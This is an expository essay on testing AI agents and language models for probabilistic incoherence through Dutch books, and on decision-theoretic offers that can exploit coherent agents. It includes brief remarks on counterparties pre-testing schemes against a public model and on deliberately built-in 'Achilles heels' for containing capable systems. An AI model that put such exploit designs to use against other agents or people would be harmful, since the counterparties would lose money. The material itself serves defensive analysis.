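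A tester can therefore play the bookie. They ask the agent for its probabilities, treat them as prices, and look for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit. To do this, they list every outcome that the events can distinguish. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_i$ be the agent's probability for event $i$. A bet of size $b_i$ costs $b_i p_i$ and pays $b_i$ if the event happens. A negative $b_i$ is a bet against the event. The arbitrage profit is

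$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

The minimum is the bookie's result in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the best such result the bookie can get by choosing the bets. The total stake is at most 1 dollar, counting each bet by its potential payout rather than its price. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly unless the list of outcomes is enormous. The tester doesn't need to know which events happened, so the test also works on forecasts for events years away.

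The arbitrage profit also measures how far the agent is from being coherent. If $\pi$ is a probability distribution over the outcomes, it gives event $i$ the probability $(M\pi)_i$, and

$$\ell(p) = \min_\pi \; \max_i \; \big|(M\pi)_i - p_i\big|$$

If we replace the agent's probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, the largest change to any of them equals the bookie's profit per dollar staked. The proof treats the problem as a game between the bookie, who picks the bets, and an opponent, who picks a coherent set of probabilities. By the minimax theorem, the result is the same if the opponent goes first. The bookie then does best by staking the whole dollar on the event where the opponent's probabilities differ most from the agent's, and earns that difference on average.

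In the rain example, the bookie earned 20 cents from two 1-dollar tickets, or 0.1 per dollar staked. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, which changes each probability by 0.1.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give a less obvious case in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, using a language model's forecasts for a stock. They measured the stock's next-day return in units of the return's recent standard deviation.

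| Event | Stated probability | Bookie's bet | Nearest coherent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buys a third of a ticket | 0.4111 |
| Return from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buys a third of a ticket | 0.3944 |
| Return from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sells a third of a ticket | 0.8056 |

The two narrow ranges together make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the bookie keeps the difference in price:

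$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,(0.8167 - 0.4000 - 0.3833) \approx 0.011$$

With 1,000-dollar tickets on all three events, the agent would lose about 33 dollars.

### How coherent fifteen language models were

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 100 stock-days (one stock on one date). The prompt showed the stock's previous 60 daily returns. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, which gave 14 possible events. They asked each question in a fresh session, as might happen if different users were asking.

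The mean profit ranged from 0.002 per dollar staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding the answers to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005 of the profit per dollar. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, a bookie could have guaranteed a profit of at least 1 cent per dollar on 6 of the 100 stock-days.

The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But some models had training data from after the dates in question, which could have improved their accuracy. A model that remembered the outcome would also look perfectly coherent.

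The bookie's guaranteed profit was larger when the questions had more logical links. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks and added 16 questions about both at once, the mean profit rose by 0.0024. Some of that increase could be automatic, since adding a question can never reduce the largest guaranteed profit, so they also compared sets of eight questions each. In the linked sets, four of the questions split one range for stock A according to what stock B did, so their answers had to add up to the probability of that range. In the other sets, the four questions were about different ranges and had no such constraint. The linked sets gave 0.001 more profit, and a similar comparison across two days gave 0.002 more.

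Irrelevant remarks in the prompt also made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The largest effects came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a remark that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. Even a mention of that morning's coffee had a measurable effect. A relevant news headline considerably raised the profit a counterparty could make, while a count of how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered it. A counterparty that writes the questions can therefore create some of the inconsistencies it bets on, so a tester should repeat the test with remarks like these added to the prompt.

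### From a test score to a safe price

Nobody could trade on these forecasts, so the profits measure inconsistency, not income. A counterparty's actual earnings would depend on how much the agent is willing to stake and on whether it charges more to sell a bet than it pays to buy one. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates the statistician Peter Walley's result that an agent with separate buying and selling prices avoids a sure loss if and only if a single coherent forecast lies between the two prices for every event.

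A builder can therefore use the arbitrage profit to work out how wide the margin has to be. In the stock example, a margin of 1.12 cents on each side of the stated probability is enough, because the bookie would then pay 80.57 cents for tickets on the two narrow ranges and receive 80.55 cents for one on the wide range. With an arbitrage profit of 0.199, the agent would need a margin of about 20 cents on each side, and few people would want to trade with it. The margin protects the agent only on the events in the test, and only while its probabilities stay the same.

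It also doesn't protect an agent whose probabilities are coherent but wrong, because a counterparty with better forecasts can still win on average. Andrews and Sarkar took their figures from a single kind of question and varied the prompts only for GPT-OSS-120B, so the other models might rank differently under different prompts.

The earlier *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of topics, using questions from prediction markets and news articles. It tested ten rules separately. One rule was that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Another was that the probability of P, times the probability of Q if P happens, must equal the probability of both. A linear program instead applies all the logical relations among a set of events at once, so it can find inconsistencies that a list of rules misses.

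Paleka and colleagues also measured profit using a market maker whose prices follow a logarithmic formula. Suppose one agent gives an event and its opposite probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 1.1, and another gives them 0.89 and 0.01, which add up to 0.9. Both totals are off by 0.1, and both pairs have an arbitrage profit of 0.05, but the logarithmic measure gives about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. The logarithmic measure makes sense if errors near 0 matter more. An agent that gives an event 0.89 should charge 11 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, but the second agent would sell it for 1 cent.

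More consistent answers went with more accurate forecasts for every forecaster tested, excluding those that did worse than always answering 50%. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules about conditional probabilities, but consistency on other rules was a poor guide to accuracy. With well-chosen rules, a consistency test can therefore give early evidence about forecasts that nobody can check for years.

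### Asking in one session or many

Averaging several answers to the same question can reduce inconsistencies caused by randomness. This helped only a little when Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five answers from GPT-OSS-120B, because 95% of its answers were the same all five times. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt worked far better and reduced the profit to roughly the level of rounding error. Asking about an event together with its opposite also helped, but pairing events with weaker logical links made the results worse.

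Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar pattern with questions about politics, technology and other news. They tested three models on 30 sets of related questions. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they could usually build a Dutch book from more than half of the sets. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the figure fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 (31B).

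The models seem able to apply the rules of probability when they can see their earlier answers. A builder can therefore ask about related events together, but a counterparty may later propose a bet that wasn't on the list. It is safer to ask the model once for the probability of each separate outcome, such as the four ranges of the stock's return, then scale the probabilities to add up to 1 and store them. Ordinary code can then price any bet by adding the probabilities of the relevant outcomes. This guarantees coherent prices, although they may still be inaccurate.

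Models may disagree with themselves partly because of how they learn. Dragonevskiy imagines training text by two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. Suppose the first author wrote 80% of the formal passages about the claim and the second wrote 80% of the casual ones. A perfect predictor of this text will give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after a casual one. A bookie can buy a ticket on the claim from the model for 20 cents by asking casually, sell it back for 80 cents by asking formally, and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data won't remove this gap, because the model is predicting the text correctly. The gap is a mistake only because the questioner chose the style, which has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

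Dragonevskiy looked for such gaps in four small models by asking for the same judgments through yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. The mean guaranteed profit was 15 cents per dollar staked for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, 2 cents for the 3-billion version and 6 cents for the 7-billion version. This pattern fits the argument, but he noticed it only after his planned measure had shown almost no inconsistency. On a related measure, the largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities but not about which of two rivers was longer.

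### Beliefs that change over time

A bookie can also exploit how an agent revises its probabilities, as in the example of the supplier whose punctuality the agent expected to underestimate. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the agent can lose this way.

They compare the agent's present forecast with the average of the forecasts it would make after the next piece of news, weighted by how likely it thinks each piece of news is. An agent that revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for taking evidence into account, always finds the two equal. Let $D$ be the largest difference between them for any event that the forecast covers. If the agent must always have enough money to cover the most it could owe on the bets it has sold, the largest share of its wealth that a bookie can take for certain is

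$$\frac{D}{1+D}$$

Suppose an agent with 1,100 dollars gives a probability of 0.6 that a shipment will arrive on time. Tomorrow's port report is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agent will then say 0.8 or 0.2. The average of those is 0.5, so $D = 0.1$. A bookie makes three trades, each at a price the agent considers fair at the time:

1. Today, the bookie sells the agent a ticket that pays 1,000 dollars if the shipment is on time, for 600 dollars.
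2. Also today, the bookie pays the agent 500 dollars for a contract that will pay 1,000 dollars times tomorrow's probability. The contract will be worth 800 or 200 dollars.
3. Tomorrow, the bookie buys a 1,000-dollar ticket on the shipment from the agent, for 800 or 200 dollars.

The agent has 1,000 dollars after today's trades. Tomorrow it pays out on the contract and receives the same amount for the ticket it sells. Its two tickets cancel, so it ends with 1,000 dollars regardless of the report and of when the shipment arrives. It has lost 100 of its 1,100 dollars, which is $0.1/1.1$, or about 9%. The bookie can't use larger tickets, because the agent couldn't cover more than 1,000 dollars. If the same gap occurred with every shipment, the agent would lose almost half its money in seven rounds.

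A tester can look for this gap without waiting for real news. Reason and colleagues draw imaginary data from a model's own predictions, update the model on the data, and repeat this many times. They then compare the average of the updated forecasts with the original forecast. Because the data come from the model's own predictions, the test separates inconsistency from inaccuracy.

The tests covered statistical models and models for tables of data, but not chatbots. On seven of the eight datasets, the most accurate model was a version of TabPFN, a neural network for tables that was tested in two versions. But on all five datasets that involved sorting items into categories, TabPFN's incoherence score was at least ten times that of a usually less accurate method. An agent with a good forecasting record may therefore still update its probabilities inconsistently.

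For language models, the closest evidence comes from Filbry and colleagues, who compared models' updates with Bayes' rule. In one task, a model had to identify a fictional protein from up to six experiments. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and described how each class of protein behaved, so Bayes' rule determined the correct probabilities. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models updated badly. By the end, they gave the correct protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments.

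The three newer models came close to the exact answers with reasoning switched on. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly with reasoning alone, and models sometimes reported results from simulations they hadn't run. Gemini matched the ideal Bayesian once it could run Python code. A builder whose agent has to update its probabilities should therefore let it calculate them with code. But the models in these tests received all their information in one conversation, so the results are weaker evidence for how well an agent would update on news it receives in different sessions over several weeks.

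### Why no test can cover every bet

The linear program needs a list of every possible outcome, which for 30 unrelated yes-or-no events has over a billion entries. Deciding whether probabilities for arbitrary logical statements are coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Dragonevskiy limits how many claims a bettor may combine. For any fixed limit, a computer can check all the allowed combinations in a reasonable time, but an agent can pass at one limit and fail at the next. Suppose three suppliers compete for a contract that only one can win, and an agent gives each a probability of 0.4. The agent passes at a limit of two, since any two of these probabilities add up to 0.8, which is less than 1. It fails at a limit of three, because a bookie can sell it tickets on all three suppliers for a total of 1.20 dollars, and at most one ticket will pay a dollar.

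Coherence is also an unrealistic standard for an agent that hasn't worked out all the consequences of what it knows. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a coherent agent must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues propose a weaker standard that a reasoner with limited computing power can meet.

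In the logical induction model, a reasoner sets a price each day for a ticket on every mathematical statement, and the ticket is worth 1 dollar if the statement is true. A slow process proves theorems one at a time. Each day a trader may buy and sell tickets, using a strategy it can compute in time polynomial in the number of days. The trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. A result counts as possible if the theorems proved so far haven't ruled it out. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy exploits it.

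Suppose the reasoner priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one ticket a day and, once the proof appeared, gain 50 cents every day, so a logical inductor has to raise its price. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high indefinitely, so each price has to settle down. Garrabrant and colleagues use arguments like these to prove that the prices become coherent in the limit and that a logical inductor learns to recognize theorems before anyone proves them. If a program can quickly list a series of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches 1, however long its proof is.

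Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the standard, but they describe the algorithm as impractical. The standard also forbids only unlimited gains by a trader. An agent could lose a million dollars to a trader in the first year and still meet it, and it sets no date by which the losses must stop. Bounded inductive rationality applies a similar standard to choices, but an agent that has to trade this year still needs a limited test on the bets it is likely to face.

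### Correcting probabilities and training against a bettor

Once a test finds an inconsistency, a program can replace the agent's probabilities with the nearest coherent ones. If it chooses the ones with the smallest total squared change, the sum of the squared errors falls in every possible outcome. In the stock example, it falls by only about 0.0004. Individual probabilities can still become less accurate. The correction lowers the probability of the wide range from 0.8167 to 0.8056, which is a worse forecast if the return falls in that range.

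Corrections have had mixed results. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked itself related questions and adjusted its answers until they were consistent. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not on other rules, and they didn't become more accurate. Dragonevskiy found that correcting a small model's answers raised its accuracy from 53% to 61% when it judged a claim and its negation, but lowered it from 50% to 47% when it judged two wordings of the same claim.

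Andrews had suggested using a bookie's guaranteed profit as a training penalty, and Dragonevskiy tried this with the smallest Qwen2.5 model. The simulated bettor could combine only two prices at a time, either for a claim and its negation or for the same claim in two formats. Training rewarded the model for correct answers and penalized it by the bettor's profit.

In the first experiment, the median profit from negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model trained only to answer correctly. But two of the four training runs traded accuracy for consistency, and their accuracy on questions that required a chain of comparisons fell to chance. The collapsed models Dragonevskiy examined had either set every probability to 0.5 or become extremely confident in mutually consistent answers that had little to do with the facts. The bettor couldn't profit from either kind of model because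 their probabilities were coherent.

A second experiment, with ten training runs, added a penalty for squared error on claims whose truth was known. Dragonevskiy later repeated it without the bettor to see which penalty caused the improvement.

| Bettor's profit | Correct answers only | With truth penalty | With truth penalty and bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation (median) | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
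| The same claim in two formats (mean) | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

The truth penalty alone did not improve consistency between formats, so the improvement seems to come from the bettor. Accuracy on new facts was about 85%, compared with 83% for the model trained only for correct answers. Eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability.

The method was less reliable with the 7-billion-parameter model. Profit from negations fell to zero, but the improvement between formats narrowly missed its target, and one of four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy. Four further runs with different settings did not collapse, but that is too few to show that the settings reliably prevent it. The study has a single author, Dragonevskiy, and has not been peer reviewed. He wrote down the criteria for success in advance but kept them in his own files, not in a public registry.

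Dragonevskiy also found a problem with his measurements from before any training. The 7-billion-parameter model had looked almost perfectly coherent within each format, but it gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1. An agent that is always certain can easily pass tests of this kind, whether or not it is right. A tester should therefore report the confidence of the answers alongside the arbitrage profit, and check a sample of the answers against known facts.

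## Protecting a coherent agent from offers designed around it

An agent can pass every test for cycles and incoherent probabilities and still lose money to a counterparty who designs an offer around it. The counterparty might predict what the agent will choose. It might promise a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the price. Or it might show the agent only the goods the agent overvalues.

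### A seller who predicts the buyer

Two agents can both maximize expected utility and still disagree about how to calculate it. An agent that follows evidential decision theory values an act by the results it would expect if it learned that it had chosen that act. One that follows causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the two quantities as

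$$E(U \mid A = a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad E(U(a))$$

where $A$ is the agent's act, $U$ is its utility, and $U(a)$ is the utility it would get if somebody stepped in and set the act to $a$. The agent works out both from its own model of the world.

The two quantities can differ when the agent's choice is a sign of something it doesn't cause. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An open box contains 1,000 dollars. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. An evidential agent takes only the closed box, because agents who do that usually find a million dollars in it. A causal agent takes both, because it can no longer change what is in the closed box and the open one adds 1,000 dollars either way.

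Nobody has a commercial reason to set up Newcomb's problem. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a similar offer that earns the seller money. The seller offers two boxes for 1 dollar each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put 3 dollars in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. Both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

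Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_0$ be the buyer's probabilities, before it decides, that the seller predicted it would buy box 1, box 2 or neither. A box contains money unless the seller predicted that the buyer would choose it, so

$$P(\text{money in box 1}) + P(\text{money in box 2}) = (p_0 + p_2) + (p_0 + p_1) = 1 + p_0 \ge 1$$

At least one box must therefore have a probability of 1/2 or more. A causal agent values that box at 1.50 dollars or more and buys it for 1 dollar. But whichever box the agent buys contains money only 25% of the time, so its average result is

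$$0.25 \times 3 - 1 = -0.25$$

An evidential agent uses this figure from the start and buys nothing. The causal agent accepts the figure once it has paid, because it can then infer from its own purchase that the box is probably empty.

The seller can profit even if her predictions are much less accurate. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The causal agent thinks one of them is worth at least $1.05, but she pays out only $0.945 on average.

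### Paying to cancel an offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the agent pays her 20 cents. The agent can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes. It knows it will buy one and treats that purchase like any other future event, so it expects to lose 25 cents. It pays the 20 cents, although it could have kept its money by declining both offers. An evidential agent would also pay if it expected to reason causally on Tuesday.

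A similar loss can occur even if no one predicts the agent's choice. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) uses the example of smoking and a genetic lesion, but a contract works just as well. Suppose a contract earns 100 dollars for an agent without a hidden fault and loses 100 dollars for an agent with it, and the fault makes agents more likely to sign. More than 75% of agents who sign have the fault, and more than 75% of those who don't sign lack it. A causal agent will sign if it thinks it probably lacks the fault, because signing can't cause the fault.

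The agent then learns from its own signature that it probably has the fault. A broker offers a side bet that pays 50 dollars if the agent has the fault and costs 150 dollars if it doesn't. The agent accepts and loses 50 dollars overall in either case.

### Whether the agent can avoid prediction

If the seller can't predict a coin toss, an agent that tosses a coin to choose a box would find 3 dollars at least half the time and make an average profit of at least 50 cents. But a causal agent never strictly prefers to toss a coin, and the seller can break any indifference by adding a cent to one box. She can also watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes if she sees one. The causal agent then avoids randomizing, and the original scheme works again.

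Some causal theorists require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that the chosen option must still look best after the agent learns that it has chosen it. None of the three options meets this requirement. If the agent learns that it will buy one box, the other looks better, and if it learns that it will buy neither, both are probably full, so buying one looks better. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, thinks that the agent should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average. If she can foresee it, Schwarz is inclined to think that no choice is stable, and he can accept that an agent that expects to buy a box should pay the 20 cents.

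Schwarz is more troubled by a case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay 60 dollars to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, 100 dollars in the one after that, and a debt of 100 dollars in the remaining one. If the agent expects to keep its box, it can be confident that its box is empty and the next one holds 100 dollars. If it expects to swap, it can be confident that its box holds the debt and the next one is empty. Either way the next box seems worth 100 dollars more, so a causal agent swaps. If the predictor was right, the agent has paid 60 dollars for an empty box. An evidential agent keeps its first box and breaks even.

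Another reply is to doubt that anyone could set up such offers, but this doubt is weaker for software, which is easier to predict than people. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that moderately accurate predictions of people are feasible with present methods, but that near-perfect ones would require simulating their thoughts. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a seller who has a deterministic agent's code can predict it perfectly. If an agent runs on a public language model, a seller can try the offer on that model first. A builder can make this harder by keeping the agent's instructions secret and letting it use private random numbers, but this defence fails once the instructions leak.

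Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest letting the agent use several probability distributions and judge each option by the distribution that makes it look worst. Either box might be empty, so the agent declines both. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but it also turns down good purchases whenever it can't settle on one set of probabilities.

### Offers that exploit evidential reasoning

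Switching to evidential decision theory protects the agent from the two boxes but exposes it to other schemes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes one in which a researcher can predict the agent well and knows whether it faces a scandal that would cost it more than $100 million. If there is no scandal and he predicts that the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't, he sends it a letter that demands $100 million and explains all this.

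For an agent that has received the letter, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential agent pays. But paying does not prevent a scandal. An agent that would refuse gets the letter only when there is a scandal anyway, and one that would pay gets it only when there isn't.

Evidential agents can also lose for certain when several copies of them act separately. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, mainly discusses one person whose memory is erased between two awakenings, but he also gives a version with two people who reason alike and share an account. With two copies of a program, it works as follows. There is a 1/4 chance that only the first copy will run, a 1/4 chance that only the second will, and a 1/2 chance that both will. The copies can't communicate, and a bookie sells them two kinds of bet:

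- before the draw, a bet for 20 dollars that pays 42 if only one copy runs;
- after the draw, a bet for 24 dollars to each copy that runs, which pays 33 if both are running.

The first bet is worth 21 dollars on average, so they buy it. A copy that finds itself running gives a probability of 2/3 to the other one running too. A causal agent then values the second bet at $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 33 = 22$ dollars and declines. An evidential agent takes its own purchase as evidence that the other copy will also buy, which doubles the 9-dollar profit if both are running:

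$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 18 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 24 = 4$$

The agent accepts. If only one copy runs, the account gains 22 dollars on the first bet and loses 24 on the second. If both run, it loses 20 on the first and gains 18 on the second. Either way, the account loses 2 dollars overall.

The evidential agent wrongly counts the other copy's purchase when it helps and ignores it when it hurts. If only the other copy runs, that copy loses 24 dollars, but the agent leaves this case out because it knows that it is running itself. Conitzer thinks it unreasonable to avoid this result by denying that one copy's choice is evidence about the other's. He is less sure that a joint loss shows that two separate agents are irrational, but a principal who owns the account loses 2 dollars either way.

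Causal reasoning doesn't always protect copies either. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, describes an agent that acts three times without remembering the other occasions. It earns 200 dollars if it never presses the right-hand button, 300 if it presses it once, nothing if it presses it twice and 100 if it presses it three times. If it assumes its other two choices match each other, pressing the button now adds 100 dollars whether or not it presses on the other occasions. So it presses the button every time and earns 100 dollars instead of the 200 it would earn by never pressing it. He proves that a causal agent avoids this problem if its decisions don't affect one another, their payoffs add up, and it weights each possibility by how often it would find itself in that position.

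### Choosing the rule before anyone studies it

A builder can avoid choosing between the two theories by asking which rule would earn the principal the most if counterparties knew it in advance. The builder picks the rule before any seller makes a prediction, so the rule helps to cause the predictions. Under this test, the rule "buy a box" loses 25 cents on average, while "decline" loses nothing. The agent should also refuse to send money in reply to the researcher's letter, and decline Conitzer's second bet, which loses 3 dollars on average over the whole experiment.

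Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a similar change to causal decision theory, in which the agent follows the plan it would have committed to earlier. They find it hard to say when "earlier" should be, since an agent that made its plan after the seller's prediction would still buy a box. For the agent's builder, the obvious choice is the moment before deployment.

The choice of rule can matter even when the agent's next decision looks easy. In a game from Weatherson (2024), *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, the agent sees a fair coin toss and announces "up" or "down". An opponent who can predict the agent's strategy then guesses the coin. The agent's payoffs are:

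| Coin | Announcement | Opponent guesses heads | Opponent guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, any sensible agent announces "up". After tails, an evidential agent compares the 44 it expects from "down" with an average of 34 from "up", and announces "down". The opponent can then infer how the coin landed, and the agent averages 42. An agent that always announces "up" reveals nothing, so the opponent has to guess and the agent averages 127.

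Gallow's version of causal decision theory always chooses "up" here, but some other versions don't, so a builder who asks for "causal decision theory" still has to say which version. Weatherson doesn't conclude that Gallow's version is better. If the payoff of 400 were less than 60, neither agent would change its choices, but the evidential agent would earn more on average. A builder therefore has to compare rules across all the deals the agent is likely to meet.

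This approach can itself be exploited. Suppose a stranger tosses a coin and will pay 10 dollars on heads, but only to agents that he predicts would pay him 1 dollar on tails. The best rule includes paying on tails, because it earns 4.50 dollars on average. But a swindler who never tossed a coin can claim that it landed tails and collect the dollar. The agent should follow such a rule only if it can check that the toss and the prediction happened.

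Ordinary trading may never reveal these weaknesses, so a tester has to construct offers like the two boxes and present them to the agent. Casper defines an Achilles heel as a weakness that causes predictably bad decisions in certain situations, but seldom or never in those a system normally encounters. He argues that even a highly capable system could have one, and that developers might deliberately build some in to help contain the system.

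### Promises of enormous rewards

A counterparty who can't predict the agent may still be able to exploit how it weighs very large stakes. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks a man named Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal's utility has no upper limit, and he considers twice as many happy days twice as good.

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* quotes the mugger's calculation. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and he thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return for handing over the wallet is therefore 100 happy days, and Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics.

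Pascal's mugging comes from a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes that, unlike Pascal's wager about God, the argument uses only finite values. Baumann (2009) points out that the mugger names the reward only after Pascal has committed himself to a probability. If that probability is $p$ and Pascal's wallet is worth $c$, the mugger only has to promise more than $c/p$.

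A purchasing agent that maximizes expected dollars has the same weakness. Suppose a message asks the agent for a 100-dollar fee to release a fortune, and the agent gives the claim a probability of one in a trillion. The sender then says the fortune is 200 trillion dollars, so the expected payoff is 200 dollars, more than the fee.

The agent could avoid this by trusting larger promises less, which makes sense because a liar can easily add zeros. If it never gives a promise of $m$ dollars a probability above $1/m$, no promise is worth more than 1 dollar to it. But the builder would have to make this hold for every claim a counterparty might invent, because one exception is enough for the scheme to work.

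A more dependable defence is to put a ceiling on utility. For example, the agent could value a gain of $x$ dollars at

$$u(x) = B\,(1 - e^{-x/B})$$

With $B$ set at 1 million, this is close to $x$ for small purchases but never exceeds 1 million. A one-in-a-trillion chance of any fortune is then worth at most a millionth of a dollar.

The ceiling makes the agent very cautious about large sums. It would rather have 5 million dollars for certain than a 99% chance of 10 million, a preference few firms would want it to have. Raising the ceiling reduces this caution but makes swindles more profitable. The ceiling also can't make up for poor probability estimates. If an agent never assigns a probability below 0.0001 to a claim it can't rule out, it will still pay almost 100 dollars for a promised fortune, and it may receive many such offers a day.

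The builder could instead have the agent ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. This protects it from the mugger but exposes it to a worse loss. Suppose a lottery will draw one of 2 million tickets. A counterparty pays the agent 1 cent to accept a debt of 10 million dollars if ticket 1 wins. The agent treats that risk as zero and accepts. The counterparty makes the same offer for every other ticket, and the agent accepts each one. The agent collects 20,000 dollars and is certain to owe 10 million.

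An agent that applied the threshold to all its debts together would stop after a few tickets. But it would still ignore any disaster, however large, with a total probability below one in a million, and someone would have to decide which risks to add together. A ceiling on utility is better for an agent that trades, because the agent remains an expected utility maximizer and the builder can calculate what the agent loses because of the ceiling.

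### Favourable bets that add up to a loss

Unlimited utility also causes trouble without any far-fetched promises. *Trust in Bayes* restates the philosopher Vann McGee's argument that if an agent's utility has no limit, the bets in an infinite series can each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. In a simple example, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and the agent values each dollar equally.

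| Bet | Agent loses if the first tails comes on | Agent wins if the first tails comes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toss 1: 1 dollar | Toss 2: 3 dollars |
| 2 | Toss 2: 4 dollars | Toss 3: 9 dollars |
| 3 | Toss 3: 10 dollars | Toss 4: 21 dollars |
| 4 | Toss 4: 22 dollars | Toss 5: 45 dollars |

In each bet the win is half as likely as the loss but more than twice as large, so the agent accepts. The series continues in the same way. If the first tails comes on toss 3, the agent wins 9 dollars on bet 2 and loses 10 on bet 3, a net loss of 1 dollar. The net loss is the same no matter which toss gives the first tails.

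Nobody can offer infinitely many of these bets, and any finite number is favourable on average, but the profit comes entirely from a large prize at the end. With ten bets, the agent wins 3,069 dollars if the first ten tosses are all heads and otherwise loses 1 dollar. With thirty, the prize is over 3 billion dollars. A broker who could never pay that can still offer the bets and will almost certainly win a dollar. The agent should therefore count only the money that a counterparty can prove it has.

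If an agent's utility has a ceiling, the prizes eventually stop being worth the risk and the agent drops out. But a ceiling doesn't solve every problem with endless offers. Suppose a counterparty offers half the maximum utility today, three quarters tomorrow, seven eighths the day after, and so on. Waiting always looks better, and an agent that always waits gets nothing. This resembles the endless series from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, where each step looked right to an agent that couldn't commit itself. A builder needs to limit the number of offers as well as the utility.

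### Many offers and noisy valuations

An agent can also overpay just by comparing many options. Suppose ten suppliers offer goods that are each worth 100 dollars to the principal, and the agent's estimates of that value have independent, normally distributed errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 dollars. The agent buys whichever good looks best, and the highest of ten estimates averages about 115 dollars. With a hundred suppliers, it averages about 125 dollars.

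| Number of equal options | Average overestimate of the apparent best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. If every supplier charges 110 dollars, an agent that uses its estimates without correcting them will usually buy and lose 10 dollars.

The usual remedy is to pull each estimate towards what such goods are normally worth. Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$. By Bayes' rule, an estimate $y$ implies an expected value of

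$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(y - m)$$

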